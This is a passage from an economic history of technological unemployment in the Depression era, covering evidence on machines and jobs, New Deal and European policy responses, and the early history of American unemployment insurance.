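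The slump made the subject far more prominent. Alexopoulos and Cohen found the phrase "technological unemployment" in 13 *New York Times* articles from the 1920s, 355 from the 1930s and 63 from the 1940s. Related phrases followed a similar pattern. These counts measure how much people worried about machines, so they can't show how many jobs machines eliminated.

President Roosevelt shared the worry. He told a press conference in 1935 that even if production returned at once to its 1929 level, only about 80 per cent of the unemployed would get jobs, because mechanisation had made industry much more efficient. In his State of the Union address of 1940 he said the country had still not found a way to employ "the surplus of our labor" that efficient industry had created. Henry Wallace, his secretary of agriculture, wrote in 1937 that many of the unemployed might never work again because machines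 and younger people had taken their places.

Economists at the time were divided. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) quotes Ewan Clague, a labour economist who expected in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them. He thought age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs.

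People who blamed machines made one or more of three claims: that machines had caused the slump, that they slowed re-employment once business revived, and that they had ruined particular trades. Each claim needs different evidence, and the last, which is the most modest, can be true even if the other two are false.

### Jerome's survey of mechanisation

The most careful early study was by Harry Jerome, a University of Wisconsin economist who worked with the National Bureau of Economic Research. *The Effects of Mechanization* (Jerome 1934) drew on factory visits in 1925 and a postal survey in 1928. Managers described 356 labour-saving changes that had removed 5,572 workers from the affected crews. Nearly two-thirds of the changes removed fewer than ten workers each. Mechanisation mostly proceeded by "nibbling away" at the workforce, and the dramatic cases in the newspapers were unusual.

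Jerome also explained why estimates of displacement varied so much. Many of them counted what he called constructive displacement, meaning the extra workers an industry would have needed if it had kept its old methods. Green's 992 men per machine were probably of this kind. Such workers may never have held the jobs in question, and the answer depends heavily on how one does the sum. Jerome imagined an industry with these figures:

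| Year | Workers | Output | Workers per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1928 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 1929 | 150 | 6,000 | 0.025 |

The industry grew from 100 workers in 1927 to 150 in 1929, yet all four ways of calculating the effect of its improvements show workers being "displaced". Making the 1929 output by 1927 methods would have taken 600 workers, 450 more than the industry employed. Making the 1927 output by 1929 methods would have taken only 25 workers, which puts the number displaced at 75. Two ways of adding up the changes year by year give 250 and 100.

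For actual industries, Jerome relied largely on estimates by the economist David Weintraub. For every 100 workers manufacturers needed in 1920, rising output per worker had eliminated 32 jobs by 1929, while growing production had added 27. Manufacturing, the main railways and coal mining together had a net loss of about one million jobs over the decade. When no recession interfered, manufacturers took about a year and a half to hire as many workers as had been displaced, though not necessarily the same people.

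Evidence about individuals was harder to find. In April 1930, census takers asked people without work why they had lost their jobs. Only 4.2 per cent of those looking for work gave an answer that officials classed as "industrial policy", a category that included the introduction of machines. Jerome thought this figure was too low, because over a third gave replies such as "no work" and dismissed workers often cannot know the real reason. Three studies had also followed displaced workers into new jobs. In one, about 54 per cent of those who found work earned at least as much as before. The figure was 46 per cent in another and lower still in the third, especially for women.

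Jerome concluded that technical change often put workers out of a job for a substantial time, and that their next job paid less. He was not convinced that it created an ever-growing body of permanently unemployed people. But he pointed out that if machines keep displacing workers and each needs time to find a job, some people will always be unemployed because of technology, though not always the same people. He surveyed factories before the slump, so his survey could not show how long displaced workers took to find jobs after 1929.

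### The National Research Project

In 1935 Harry Hopkins, who ran the New Deal's main work-relief agency, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), sponsored a much larger inquiry called the National Research Project. Weintraub directed it. *The Research Program of the National Research Project*, a 1937 WPA paper by Irving Kaplan, the associate director, describes its methods. Investigators surveyed more than 700 factories and collected the job histories of over 20,000 workers. They also analysed the personnel records of some 400,000 employees of 13 railways to see who had lost work between 1924 and 1933 and for how long.

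Hopkins's agency began the project believing that machines were causing unemployment, but Kaplan refused to count the "technologically unemployed" at all. He gave the example of a mine that installs a coal-loading machine and dismisses some of its hand loaders. If the mine would otherwise have closed, the machine may have saved the jobs of those who stayed. If the mine then takes customers from another mine, workers there may lose their jobs because of a machine they have never seen. Kaplan also imagined nine displaced men, of whom one opened a grocery, one peddled shoelaces, one fell ill and only one was still looking for work, and it was not obvious how many of them should be counted.

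He also noticed that firms usually bought new equipment when they were expanding, and often moved the workers it replaced to other tasks. They dismissed them only later, when sales fell, which makes the effects of machines and slumps hard to separate. A worker laid off in 1931 might have lost the job because of a machine that had arrived in 1927, though neither the worker nor the employer would necessarily have blamed the machine.

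Kaplan proposed comparing growth rates instead. Unemployment rises when output grows more slowly than the combined growth rates of output per worker and the labour force. If each worker produces 2 per cent more every year and the labour force grows by 1 per cent, output has to grow by about 3 per cent to keep unemployment steady.

The project's case studies found that new machinery displaced workers in individual firms. But Alexopoulos and Cohen report that its investigators warned against applying these results to the whole economy, because a study of one factory leaves out the people who build and repair the machines. In 1940 Congress authorised the Bureau of Labor Statistics to continue studying productivity and technological change, and the bureau extended the project's figures.

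### Machines and the start of the slump

The claim that machines caused the slump is the weakest of the three. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) gives an estimate of only 3.2 per cent for unemployment in 1929, so after a decade of rapid mechanisation most displaced workers had either found other work or stopped looking. Weintraub's one million lost jobs were also too few to explain unemployment in 1933. Even if all those workers had still been unemployed that year, they would have made up less than a tenth of the total of nearly 13 million.

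The pattern of the slump also doesn't fit this explanation. If machines had been replacing workers, output should have held up while employment fell. Instead, American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. According to Alexopoulos and Cohen, output per worker also fell in the early 1930s and began to recover only around 1934. Factories were producing far less because they could not sell their goods, rather than making the same amount with fewer people.

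Machines could still have contributed indirectly. The New Republic had suggested in 1927 that displaced workers were buying less, which would lead to further dismissals. This may have happened in some towns, but low unemployment in 1929 makes it an unlikely cause of a national collapse. Jerome argued more convincingly that as industries mechanise, more people work at making machinery, which customers can easily put off buying when business is bad. By one measure, growth in machinery output in the 1920s was almost five times as unstable as growth in the output of consumer goods such as food. Mechanisation may therefore have deepened the slump by putting more jobs in an industry that contracts sharply in any recession.

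### Machines and the slow return to work

It is more plausible that machines slowed re-employment after 1933. In *Technology and Livelihood*, Fledderus and van Kleeck (1944) recall that employment lagged behind production during the recovery, so many people began to wonder whether inventions were taking away their livelihoods.

Field confirmed that productivity was rising unusually fast. He measured multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. Productivity usually falls in a slump and rebounds in a recovery, so its measured growth depends on the years compared. The economist John Kendrick had earlier compared 1929 with 1937 and found growth of 1.6 per cent a year, slower than in the 1920s. But 14.3 per cent of the labour force was still unemployed in 1937. Field instead compared 1929 with 1941, when unemployment was down to 9.9 per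 cent and war production was still too small for manufacturers to have learned much from it. He found growth of about 2.3 per cent a year, the fastest of any comparable peacetime period in the century.

According to a Hoover Institution review of Field's later book, about as many people were working in 1941 as in 1929, but they produced between 33 and 40 per cent more. Roosevelt was therefore right that returning to 1929's output would not bring back all the jobs.

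Machines were not necessarily to blame for the gap. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units in 1929, and ten years later output per worker has risen by 15 per cent and 108 people want jobs. If output only returns to its old level, employers need 87 workers and 21 people are unemployed. If output grows to 124 units, all 108 have jobs. Roosevelt held output at the 1929 level in his calculation, so he attributed to machines a shortage of jobs that higher sales would have removed. His figure is best read as a measure of how far spending had to rise.

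Whether new technology itself raised spending is a question that Alexopoulos and Cohen tried to answer. To measure innovation, they counted new books on technology in the catalogue of the Library of Congress for each year from 1909 to 1949. Publishers tend to bring out manuals when a technology goes on sale, whereas a patent may come years earlier, and an important technology attracts more books than a minor one. They then estimated an equation of this form:

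ln E(t) = a + bt + ct² + r ln E(t − 1) + s ln X(t − 1) + e(t)

E is employment per person, X is the number of new titles, the terms in t allow for a long-run trend, and e is the unexplained remainder. If machines destroy jobs overall, s should be negative, since employment would tend to be lower the year after unusually many new titles appeared.

Alexopoulos and Cohen found no sign that machines caused the unemployment of the 1930s. New electrical and automotive technology was followed by higher employment, probably because it gave people new things to make and buy. Over six years, automotive innovation accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the variation in manufacturing employment and almost 20 per cent of the variation in unemployment. Factory machinery, the technology that worried people most in the 1930s, had little overall effect. They suggest that the jobs it eliminated and those it created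 may have cancelled out.

The study covers only 41 years, including two world wars. It also estimates an average relationship, which may not have held during a depression. The results barely changed when Alexopoulos and Cohen excluded 1934 to 1939, so the New Deal years were not distorting the average. But we can't tell from this how technology affected jobs during those years.

The ups and downs of employment suggest that weak spending was the main problem. Private employment outside farming rose from 27.7 million in 1932 to 34.6 million in 1937, according to Fortune's *How Can the U.S. Achieve Full Employment?* (1939), even though productivity was rising fast. Employers then cut more than two million jobs in 1938, when the economy went back into recession without any sudden increase in mechanisation.

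The usual unemployment figures also make re-employment look slower than it was because, as the economist Michael Darby pointed out in *Three-And-A-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (1976), they count people in government work-relief jobs as unemployed. Counting these people as employed lowers the unemployment rate for the years 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points. The usual figures still have some merit for judging the effect of machines, because a displaced worker in a relief job had an income but had not yet found work in another industry.

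Because productivity had grown rapidly, each extra dollar of sales created fewer jobs than it would have in 1929. But some of the same innovations also created sales and jobs, and on the available evidence they did not reduce employment overall. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian have argued that New Deal policies held back hiring, and Alexopoulos and Cohen suspect the same. Their own results do little to establish this, since ruling out machines leaves several other possible causes, including weak demand.

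### Telephone operators and other lost trades

Machines ruined particular trades. Cinemas cut their musicians by about half when they began to show films with recorded sound. Automatic machines for making glass bottles reduced the labour required by at least 86 per cent. Jerome gives both examples, but neither shows what became of the workers.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) shows how automation affected telephone operators. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and almost all of them were young, white and American-born. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced operators in more than half of its network with mechanical switches that let customers dial local calls themselves.

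Smaller cities usually switched from manual to automatic telephone exchanges all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the switch in 261 cities of up to 100,000 people, and compared these with similar cities that still had manual exchanges. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Operators made up only about 2 per cent of employed women of that age, but turnover was high, so as many as 10 to 15 per cent of them might otherwise have started out in the job.

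National totals did not show this loss, because telephone use was growing so fast that the number of operators still rose. Jerome's figures show that the Bell system, which AT&T owned, employed 118,470 operators in 1921 and 143,979 in 1930.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual operators through successive censuses, using family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to find women who had married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched to dialling with working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, the operators whose exchanges had switched were less likely to be working, and older women were especially likely to have left the workforce. Those who did have jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had found other work in the telephone industry.

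Young women who reached working age after the change did much better, and were as likely to have jobs as earlier generations had been. Many became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, and others took lower-paid work in places like restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many of them.

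Other work absorbed fewer people in cities where the Depression had reduced demand. In those cities, and in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of other work. This is some of the best evidence that the Depression and the machines made each other's effects worse.

The operators were unusual in some ways. Many women of the time stopped paid work when they married, so losing a job changed fewer careers than it would have among men of the same age. Clerical work was also expanding rapidly, while a middle-aged glass blower or cinema musician had no equivalent to turn to. The study therefore gives a fairly optimistic picture of how a local economy adjusts, and even in this case the women who already held the jobs ended up worse off.

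### Full employment in wartime

In the late 1930s a federal committee calculated that idle labour had cost the country $200 billion in lost income between 1930 and 1937. Time magazine criticised the report's timing because a war boom was about to end unemployment. Annual military spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1941 to $80.5 billion in 1945, and by 1944 only about 1 per cent of the labour force was unemployed.

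When spending rose during the war, employers hired millions of people who had been out of work, including many whom Wallace had feared would never work again. If machines had made these people permanently unnecessary, the extra spending should have raised prices or profits without putting them to work. Industry did not have to give up its machines to employ them. Between early 1942 and late 1944 aircraft factories raised output per worker by 160 per cent, far faster than most industries had in the 1930s. But airframe output grew sixfold, so the factories needed more than twice as much labour. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) says civilian spending hardly fell during the war, because the resources for military production came almost entirely from higher employment and productivity.

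This is strong evidence against permanent, economy-wide technological unemployment, but it is limited because the war also removed workers from the labour market. The armed forces grew from 1.8 million people in 1941 to 12.1 million in 1945. That increase was nearly twice the number of people unemployed in 1941, so conscription alone could have emptied the relief rolls. Mechanisation also slowed outside the munitions industries. Field notes that output per hour in those other industries fell in 1942 and 1943, as the war drew away skilled workers, managers and new equipment.

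Fledderus and van Kleeck wrote in 1944 that many people expected mass unemployment to return with peace. The years after the war are therefore a better test of whether machines caused the unemployment of the 1930s. Most soldiers came home, military orders collapsed and manufacturers kept their new methods, yet unemployment was only about 4 per cent in 1946 and 1947.

The recovery is not evidence of what started the slump, since government orders would have created jobs whatever had destroyed the earlier ones. It is also weak evidence of how workers in particular trades fared. A cigar maker who lost work to a machine in 1929 might have been earning good wages in a shipyard by 1943, but only after more than a decade of poor job prospects, and in a job that existed because of the war.

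## What governments did about lost jobs in the 1930s

Weak spending caused most of the unemployment of the 1930s, but governments acted before economists had agreed on this. In 1933 the United States limited how long a cotton loom could run, created public jobs for millions of people and paid farmers to grow less cotton, while Germany banned cigar-making machines. Few of these measures were aimed mainly at machines. Even the limit on looms was largely meant to stop mills from making more cloth than they could sell.

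### Eighty hours a week for a loom

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each American industry write a "code of fair competition", which became law once President Roosevelt approved it. The act's declaration of policy, reprinted in the International Labour Office's *National Recovery Measures in the United States* (1933), mentions unemployment, unfair competition and weak purchasing power, but not machinery.

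The cotton code limited most mill workers to 40 hours a week and set a minimum weekly wage of $12 in the South and $13 in the North. The National Recovery Administration's *Amendments to Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1933) extended the code to thread and finishing mills that November. Mills could run their productive machinery for at most two shifts of 40 hours a week each.

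To see what this did to jobs, suppose a mill has M looms, each running H hours a week, and each weaver minds k looms for h hours. The mill then needs this many weavers:

N = MH/(kh)

With 1,000 looms and ten looms per weaver, the possible schedules include these:

| Schedule | Loom-hours a week | Weavers |
|---|---|---|
| Two 55-hour shifts | 110,000 | 200 |
| Two 40-hour shifts, as the code allowed | 80,000 | 200 |
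| Three 40-hour shifts, which the code forbade | 120,000 | 300 |

A mill that had been running two long shifts would therefore keep the same number of weavers and produce 27 per cent less cloth. If it had enough orders, the limit on workers' hours would have given it a reason to add a third shift and hire 100 more people, but the limit on machine hours prevented this. Mills with idle looms might get the orders instead, which would help their towns but add no jobs to the industry as a whole.

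The code also allowed a committee of the industry's trade associations to recommend that mills obtain a certificate before adding machinery, though not for replacing a similar number of looms or spindles. The mill in the example could therefore have swapped its looms for 1,000 automatic ones, given each weaver twenty instead of ten, and halved its workforce without breaking this rule. The steel code similarly barred companies from starting to build new blast furnaces or other steelmaking capacity (Taylor and Klein, 2008, *An Anatomy of a Cartel*). Both codes limited capacity but did little to stop machines from replacing workers.

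Mill owners evidently found the cotton code useful. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6206-A* (1933) notes that they asked him to drop a condition that would have ended his approval after four months. According to the government's *Codes of fair competition* (1933), that November he refused a request for an exemption from the machine-hour limit. Later volumes list tighter temporary limits for makers of wide bed sheeting and fine cotton goods, and another volume lists one for cloth-printing machines in February 1934.

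These extra limits could lower workers' pay. If a mill cut both shifts from 40 hours to 30 without raising hourly pay, a Southern worker on the minimum wage would earn $9 a week instead of $12. A cut of this size in the summer of 1934 helped provoke a national textile strike that September. The strikers also objected to the "stretch-out", the practice of giving each worker more machines to mind. Many of them knew this form of displacement best, and the limit on machine hours did not restrict it.

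### How the codes lost their force

A firm that broke a code risked a fine of up to $500 a day, and its owner could go to prison for up to six months. The Roosevelt administration relied more on the Blue Eagle, an emblem that complying firms could display, and urged consumers to boycott firms without it. In October 1933 Theodore Rahutis, a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, received a telegram ordering him to give up his emblem for violating the wage and hour rules. He told reporters he would try to get it back.

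Taylor and Klein explain the codes' decline by comparing what a firm gained from cheating with the punishment it expected. Suppose breaking the code is worth $400 to a firm, and losing the Blue Eagle emblem would cost it $1,000 in sales. If the owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of losing the emblem, the expected cost is $500 and the firm obeys. If the owner later lowers that estimate to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to $100 and cheating becomes profitable.

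The compliance division had 54 offices and about 1,400 staff, but local officials could only explain the rules and threaten further action. Only Washington could withdraw an emblem, and a fine required another agency to take up the case. In the spring of 1934, as firms saw violators go unpunished, more of them broke the rules. Taylor and Klein support this explanation with data on output and wages in different industries. The explanation may fit the machine limits less well than rules on wages or prices, because a night shift is hard to hide.

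The Supreme Court struck down the code system in May 1935, near the end of the two years Congress had allowed for this emergency measure. The limits on looms ended with it, and no general restriction on machinery replaced them.

### Germany's ban on cigar machines

Germany's ban was more directly about jobs. In 1929 the region between Offenburg and Emmendingen in Baden had 263 tobacco-processing plants with about 13,000 workers. Sweden and the Netherlands were already exporting machines that could do much of the work. In 1933 the Nazi government banned such machines to save jobs and for propaganda value, according to the Oberrheinisches Tabakmuseum Mahlberg's *Machine Shop*.

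About nine in ten of Baden's tobacco workers were women. The government was therefore preserving women's factory jobs while offering couples marriage loans if the wife stopped work. Both policies were supposed to reduce unemployment. The ban on machines was not quite complete, since makers of cheroots, a cheaper kind of cigar, continued to use them.

Germany was short of labour by the late 1930s, so the original reason for the ban no longer applied, but the ban stayed in force until the 1950s. By then German producers could not keep up with their European competitors. In 1955 the cigar makers' association in Upper Baden had only 77 producing members, and within two years 58 of them had accepted government help to close their businesses. The survivors had to start with second-hand machines from abroad.

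The ban probably made the eventual losses more abrupt, though some of them came from smokers switching to cigarettes. Jean-Baptiste Say's warning about foreign competition applied less while Germany tightly controlled its imports, and much more once trade revived after the war. The ban seems to have preserved jobs for roughly twenty years, but also to have left the industry with old methods and too few people who knew how to use modern equipment.

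### Proposals to tax machines

Many Americans wanted to tax labour-saving machines rather than ban them. In *The Machine Taxers*, Woirol (2018) traces the idea from conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers to proposals in Washington. The tax was popular throughout the Depression, although professional economists did not support it. One critic of the bill that became the Social Security Act suggested using such a tax to pay for old-age pensions and unemployment insurance.

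The most developed proposal was a "labour differential tax", sponsored in 1940 by Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, who said it would "balance men and machines". According to *Men and Machines* (1940), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Times-Age, the tax would have fallen on a firm's gross income minus wages and materials. Firms that used more labour than average would have benefited.

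Two hypothetical firms each sell goods worth $100,000 and spend $40,000 on materials. The first pays $50,000 in wages, so its taxable amount is $10,000. The second has more machinery and pays only $20,000 in wages, leaving $40,000 to be taxed. A 10 per cent tax would cost the first firm $1,000 and the second $4,000, before any credit for employing more people.

With this design, governments did not have to decide which machines save labour, but the tax did not fall on machines alone. The amount left after wages and materials also includes rent, interest and profit. A firm in an expensive building might pay more than a mechanised factory on cheap land, and a firm that invented a popular product might pay more because it was profitable.

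The newspaper report, which drew on the *Christian Science Monitor*, objected that machines had created more jobs than they destroyed in the long run and that manufacturers already paid property tax on them. But it conceded that the payroll taxes that financed social security might discourage hiring, and this weakened the case against the bill. If a tax on wages makes workers more expensive compared with machines, there is a case for correcting the imbalance, although cutting the payroll tax would be simpler.

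Congress did not adopt the tax. Woirol attributes the movement's rapid decline after 1940 to the rise of Keynesian economics, which explained unemployment as the result of too little spending, and to accusations that the tax was hostile to progress. Its supporters had also given few details of how it would work. Wartime demand for labour probably mattered too, since a tax to discourage machines made little sense when factories were short of workers. The tax historian Joseph Thorndike, in an article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Thorndike* (2026), calls these proposals a forgotten ancestor of current plans to tax AI.

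### Dividing the work among more people

Supporters of shorter hours often accepted that machines had reduced the need for labour, but wanted to share the remaining work among more people. In April 1933 the US Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama to bar goods from interstate trade if the people who made them worked more than 30 hours a week. The unions strongly supported it, but Roosevelt's advisers thought one limit for every industry was too rigid. The bill also did nothing to protect weekly pay.

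The administration replaced the bill with the recovery act and its industry codes. While industries were writing their codes, it asked employers to sign a temporary agreement to pay at least 35 to 40 cents an hour and limit working hours. Congress kept the 30-hour week for projects funded by the act's public works programme. It also told contractors on those projects to use human labour instead of machinery where feasible. This was one of the few New Deal rules that deliberately favoured workers over machines.

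Somebody always bears the cost of work sharing. Suppose 100 people work 48 hours a week. If the firm still needs 4,800 hours of work, a 40-hour limit creates 20 jobs. But if the firm must keep weekly pay the same, its hourly wage rises by 20 per cent, which may lead it to produce less or install machines. If it keeps the hourly wage the same, the original workers lose a sixth of their income.

Under the American codes, employers bore much of this cost. Taylor and Klein report that the average wage rose from 35 to 43 cents an hour in the year after the recovery act passed. That was enough to keep weekly pay steady for someone whose hours had fallen from 49 to 40, but it also made it more expensive to hire the additional people the shorter week was meant to employ.

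France ran a larger experiment in June 1936, when the new Popular Front government, a left-wing coalition led by Léon Blum, cut the legal working week from 48 hours to 40 without cutting weekly pay. It also encouraged a general wage rise, so many employers' hourly costs increased by more than 20 per cent. Some firms hired more people, but others could not find enough skilled workers to make up the lost hours.

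The government introduced the limit at different times in different industries, which helps economists separate its effects from those of other policies. Jérémie Cohen-Setton, Joshua Hausman and Johannes Wieland used this variation in *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression* (2017) and found that the law helped hold down output and raise prices. France had devalued its currency in September 1936. In many other countries, devaluation had been followed by recovery, but French output stagnated. In November 1938 a new finance minister, Paul Reynaud, made overtime much cheaper and easier to use.

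The American Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 was more cautious. It required employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours above 44 a week, a threshold that fell to 40 by 1940. It also set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour. The act did not cover farm workers and many others. Factory workers were already averaging fewer than 40 hours because business was slow, so the overtime rule could not have created many factory jobs at first.

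The act shortened some people's hours. Dora Costa's *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2000) compares wholesale trade, which the act covered, with retail trade, which it mostly did not. The share of people working more than 40 hours a week fell in wholesale trade, especially in the South. Employers elsewhere could offset overtime pay by lowering the basic hourly rate, but in the South the minimum wage often prevented this. These results are good evidence that the act reduced hours, but they don't show how many unemployed people found work as a result.

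### Jobs on the railways

The Emergency Railroad Transportation Act, which Roosevelt signed on the same day as the recovery act, gave stronger protection to railway workers. It was meant to save money by persuading or ordering railways to share terminals and track and stop duplicating services, which would normally have eliminated many jobs.

Congress therefore prohibited railways from using these measures to reduce their workforce below its level in May 1933. They could lower that figure as people died, retired or resigned, but by no more than 5 per cent a year. If a railway with 10,000 employees lost 800 this way in a year, it could use the act to leave only 500 of those positions unfilled. The measures also could not leave any employee with worse pay, and railways had to compensate workers for property losses and expenses when their work moved elsewhere.

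This was close to a guarantee of a job for life during a merger. The law protected a clerk whose office closed because two railways had combined their services under the act, but not one who lost the same job because freight traffic had fallen or the company had bought an accounting machine.

The protection also reduced the savings that Congress wanted. Wages were a large part of railway costs, so companies had less reason to combine services if they had to keep nearly everyone. The emergency powers expired in 1936 after an extension, but by then the unions had negotiated an agreement with most of the large railways. It gave the railways more freedom to cut jobs, but workers who lost theirs through a merger or similar change could receive 60 per cent of their former pay for up to five years, depending on their length of service.

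### Relief and public jobs

Most unemployed Americans who received help got it because they were poor, regardless of why they had lost their jobs. The Federal Emergency Relief Act of May 1933 provided up to $500 million for the states. Congress justified the money by citing the "increasing inadequacy of State and local relief funds", according to the International Labour Office text. Poor relief had been a local responsibility, as in England, and many local governments had run out of money when the need was greatest.

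Federal work relief then grew quickly. The Civil Works Administration, a temporary agency created in November 1933, employed more than four million people by January 1934, about a third of the number unemployed in 1933. Roosevelt closed it that spring, partly because of the cost. From 1935, the WPA replaced most federal relief payments with jobs, and it employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in November 1938. A separate programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, employed about half a million young men in 1935, mainly in forests and parks.

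The WPA normally accepted one worker from each family in need and paid less per month than a full-time private job. It built roads, schools and airports, so most of its jobs suited people who could do construction work. But its music project employed some 15,000 musicians at its peak, including some who had lost work when cinemas began to show sound films. For them, the WPA was a passive response to technology that happened to provide work in their own trade.

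Jobs with the Works Progress Administration (WPA) were uncertain because their number depended on how much money Congress voted each year. People who met all the conditions could still fail to get one. In 1939 Congress required the WPA to dismiss most workers after 18 continuous months, a rule that made little sense for people whose old trades had vanished. The programme kept millions of families from destitution, but it left no lasting right to a public job. The government closed it in 1943, when the war had created enough other work.

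Sweden followed a similar course with a smaller programme. The Social Democrats took office in 1932 and made a deal with the farmers' party the next year. The farmers got higher prices for their products, and in return their party supported public works that paid ordinary wages. Earlier relief jobs had paid less than the lowest wage for unskilled labour, to push people back into private work.

Unemployment among Swedish union members fell from about 23 per cent in 1933 to about 11 per cent in 1937. The programme helped, but it cannot explain most of this improvement, because a building strike delayed many projects until 1934 and Sweden had already made its exports cheaper by leaving the gold standard in 1931. The programme's more lasting importance was political, because it showed that workers and farmers could agree to use the national budget against unemployment.

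### Paying landlords to grow less cotton

American farm policy instead reduced work for some of the country's poorest workers. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of May 1933 aimed to raise farm prices by paying farmers to produce less. That meant less work for the sharecroppers who grew much of the South's cotton, working a landlord's plot with the landlord's tools and animals in exchange for a share of the crop.

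If a plantation has 400 acres of cotton and each sharecropper can work 20, the landlord needs 20 families. A 40 per cent cut, roughly what the programme sought in 1934, leaves enough work for 12. Landlords also had a reason to evict the remaining families and hire day labourers, because sharecroppers were entitled to part of the crop and some of the government payment, while labourers were owed only wages.

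The contracts asked landlords to keep their usual number of tenants as far as possible, but the wording was vague, and landlords had great influence on the local committees that handled many complaints. When government lawyers tried to interpret the rule more strictly in early 1935, the head of the programme had several of them dismissed. Black and white tenants in Arkansas had already formed a union to resist evictions.

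In *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* (2013), Briggs Depew, Price Fishback and Paul Rhode compare changes in farm labour across cotton counties to test the programme's effect. They estimate that it displaced significant numbers of Black and white sharecroppers, as well as Black share tenants, who had more control over their own farming. The comparison matters because falling cotton prices and migration would have changed Southern farming even without the programme.

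The census counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930, 716,000 in 1935 and 541,000 in 1940. Without the programme, the number might have risen between 1930 and 1935, because unemployment in the cities was sending people back to the land. The programme did not cause all of the later decline, since some landlords were buying tractors. But government payments could help them buy the tractors, so the effects of the policy and the machines are hard to separate. Workers still picked nearly all the cotton by hand, however, so many families lost their places well before the mechanical cotton picker became common.

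### What survived after 1945

The measures that lasted were mostly those that did not depend on emergency spending or require officials to hold back machines.

| Measure | Main target | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on machine hours and capacity | Overproduction in the slump | Ended in 1935 |
| Proposed US machine taxes | Machines | Never became law |
| German ban on cigar machines | Machines | Ended in the 1950s |
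| Black's thirty-hour bill | Machines and the slump | Never became law |
| Fair Labor Standards Act | Long hours and low pay | Still in force |
| French forty-hour week | Unemployment and long hours | Weakened in 1938, revived after the war with more room for overtime |
| US railway job protection | Mergers and shared services | Continued by agreement and later law |
| Federal work relief | The slump | Ended by 1943 |
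| Swedish crisis programme | The slump | Its works wound down, but the state kept a larger role in employment |
| US farm payments | Low farm prices | Continued in changed forms |

This record supports Vickers and Ziebarth's view that the New Deal's main programmes were a response to the slump. Work relief reached far more people than any restriction on machinery, and officials selected recipients by need. Where American policy did restrict machines, it usually protected producers from low prices, much as the old guilds had protected their members from competition.

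Of these measures, the Fair Labor Standards Act comes closest to a permanent change. It gave many workers a legal right to overtime pay, and later Congresses extended it instead of letting it expire. But that right covered only people with jobs, so it did not help workers whose trades had disappeared.

The railway protections did apply to people whose jobs had gone for good. In 1940 Congress made them permanent by requiring federal regulators to protect employees when approving a railway merger. But the rules still covered only job losses caused by mergers. When diesel locomotives removed the need for firemen to tend fires, the firemen could not rely on these rules and had to bargain separately to keep their jobs on the locomotives.

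## Why the United States adopted unemployment insurance in 1935

The railway rules covered one industry, but in August 1935 Congress passed a much broader measure, the Social Security Act, which led every state to insure most of its factory, shop and office workers against unemployment. The United States had by then been a major industrial country for decades and had gone through several severe depressions without such a scheme, so it is a good test of why governments finally acted.

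### Failed proposals before 1932

The federal Bureau of Labor had blamed unemployment on mechanisation in 1886, but no state legislature received a bill for unemployment insurance until 1916. That first bill, in Massachusetts, copied the British act of 1911 and never came to a vote, according to *An Historical Account of Unemployment Insurance in the Social Security Act* by Edwin Witte, a Wisconsin economist who directed the staff that prepared the 1935 law. Also in 1916, Socialist congressman Meyer London asked the House to set up a committee to draft a national scheme. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, testified against insurance and called it "socialist".

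Wisconsin came closest to passing an unemployment insurance law in the 1920s. A bill drafted by the economist John R. Commons failed by one vote in 1921. Supporters reintroduced it in every legislature for the next ten years but never came as close again. In 1928 the Senate ordered an inquiry into unemployment insurance at Senator James Couzens's request. The subcommittee concluded that compulsory insurance was premature and that employers should set up their own funds. Few employers did. Bortz's *Early History of Unemployment Insurance* counts only 106,000 workers in voluntary plans in 1928–29, a third of whom got their benefits from unions rather than companies.

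The AFL still opposed compulsory insurance after the slump began. Governments had often sent troops to break strikes, so its leaders distrusted any scheme that officials would run. At the 1930 convention, Victor Olander of the seamen's union argued that workers would avoid campaigns for better pay for fear of losing their right to benefits. The leadership preferred a shorter working week. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History*, the California federation and then the Teamsters broke with the AFL's opposition to insurance, and by 1932 union leaders could no longer defend it to millions of unemployed workers. The AFL endorsed unemployment insurance that November, several months after Wisconsin had passed the country's first law.

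### Wisconsin's employer accounts

Harold Groves, a former student of Commons, won over some of the bill's opponents by exempting farmers and giving each employer a separate account, so that no firm would pay for another's layoffs. He also proposed that the law not take effect if employers covered 175,000 workers through private funds within two years. Employers fell short, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*, and the scheme began in July 1934.

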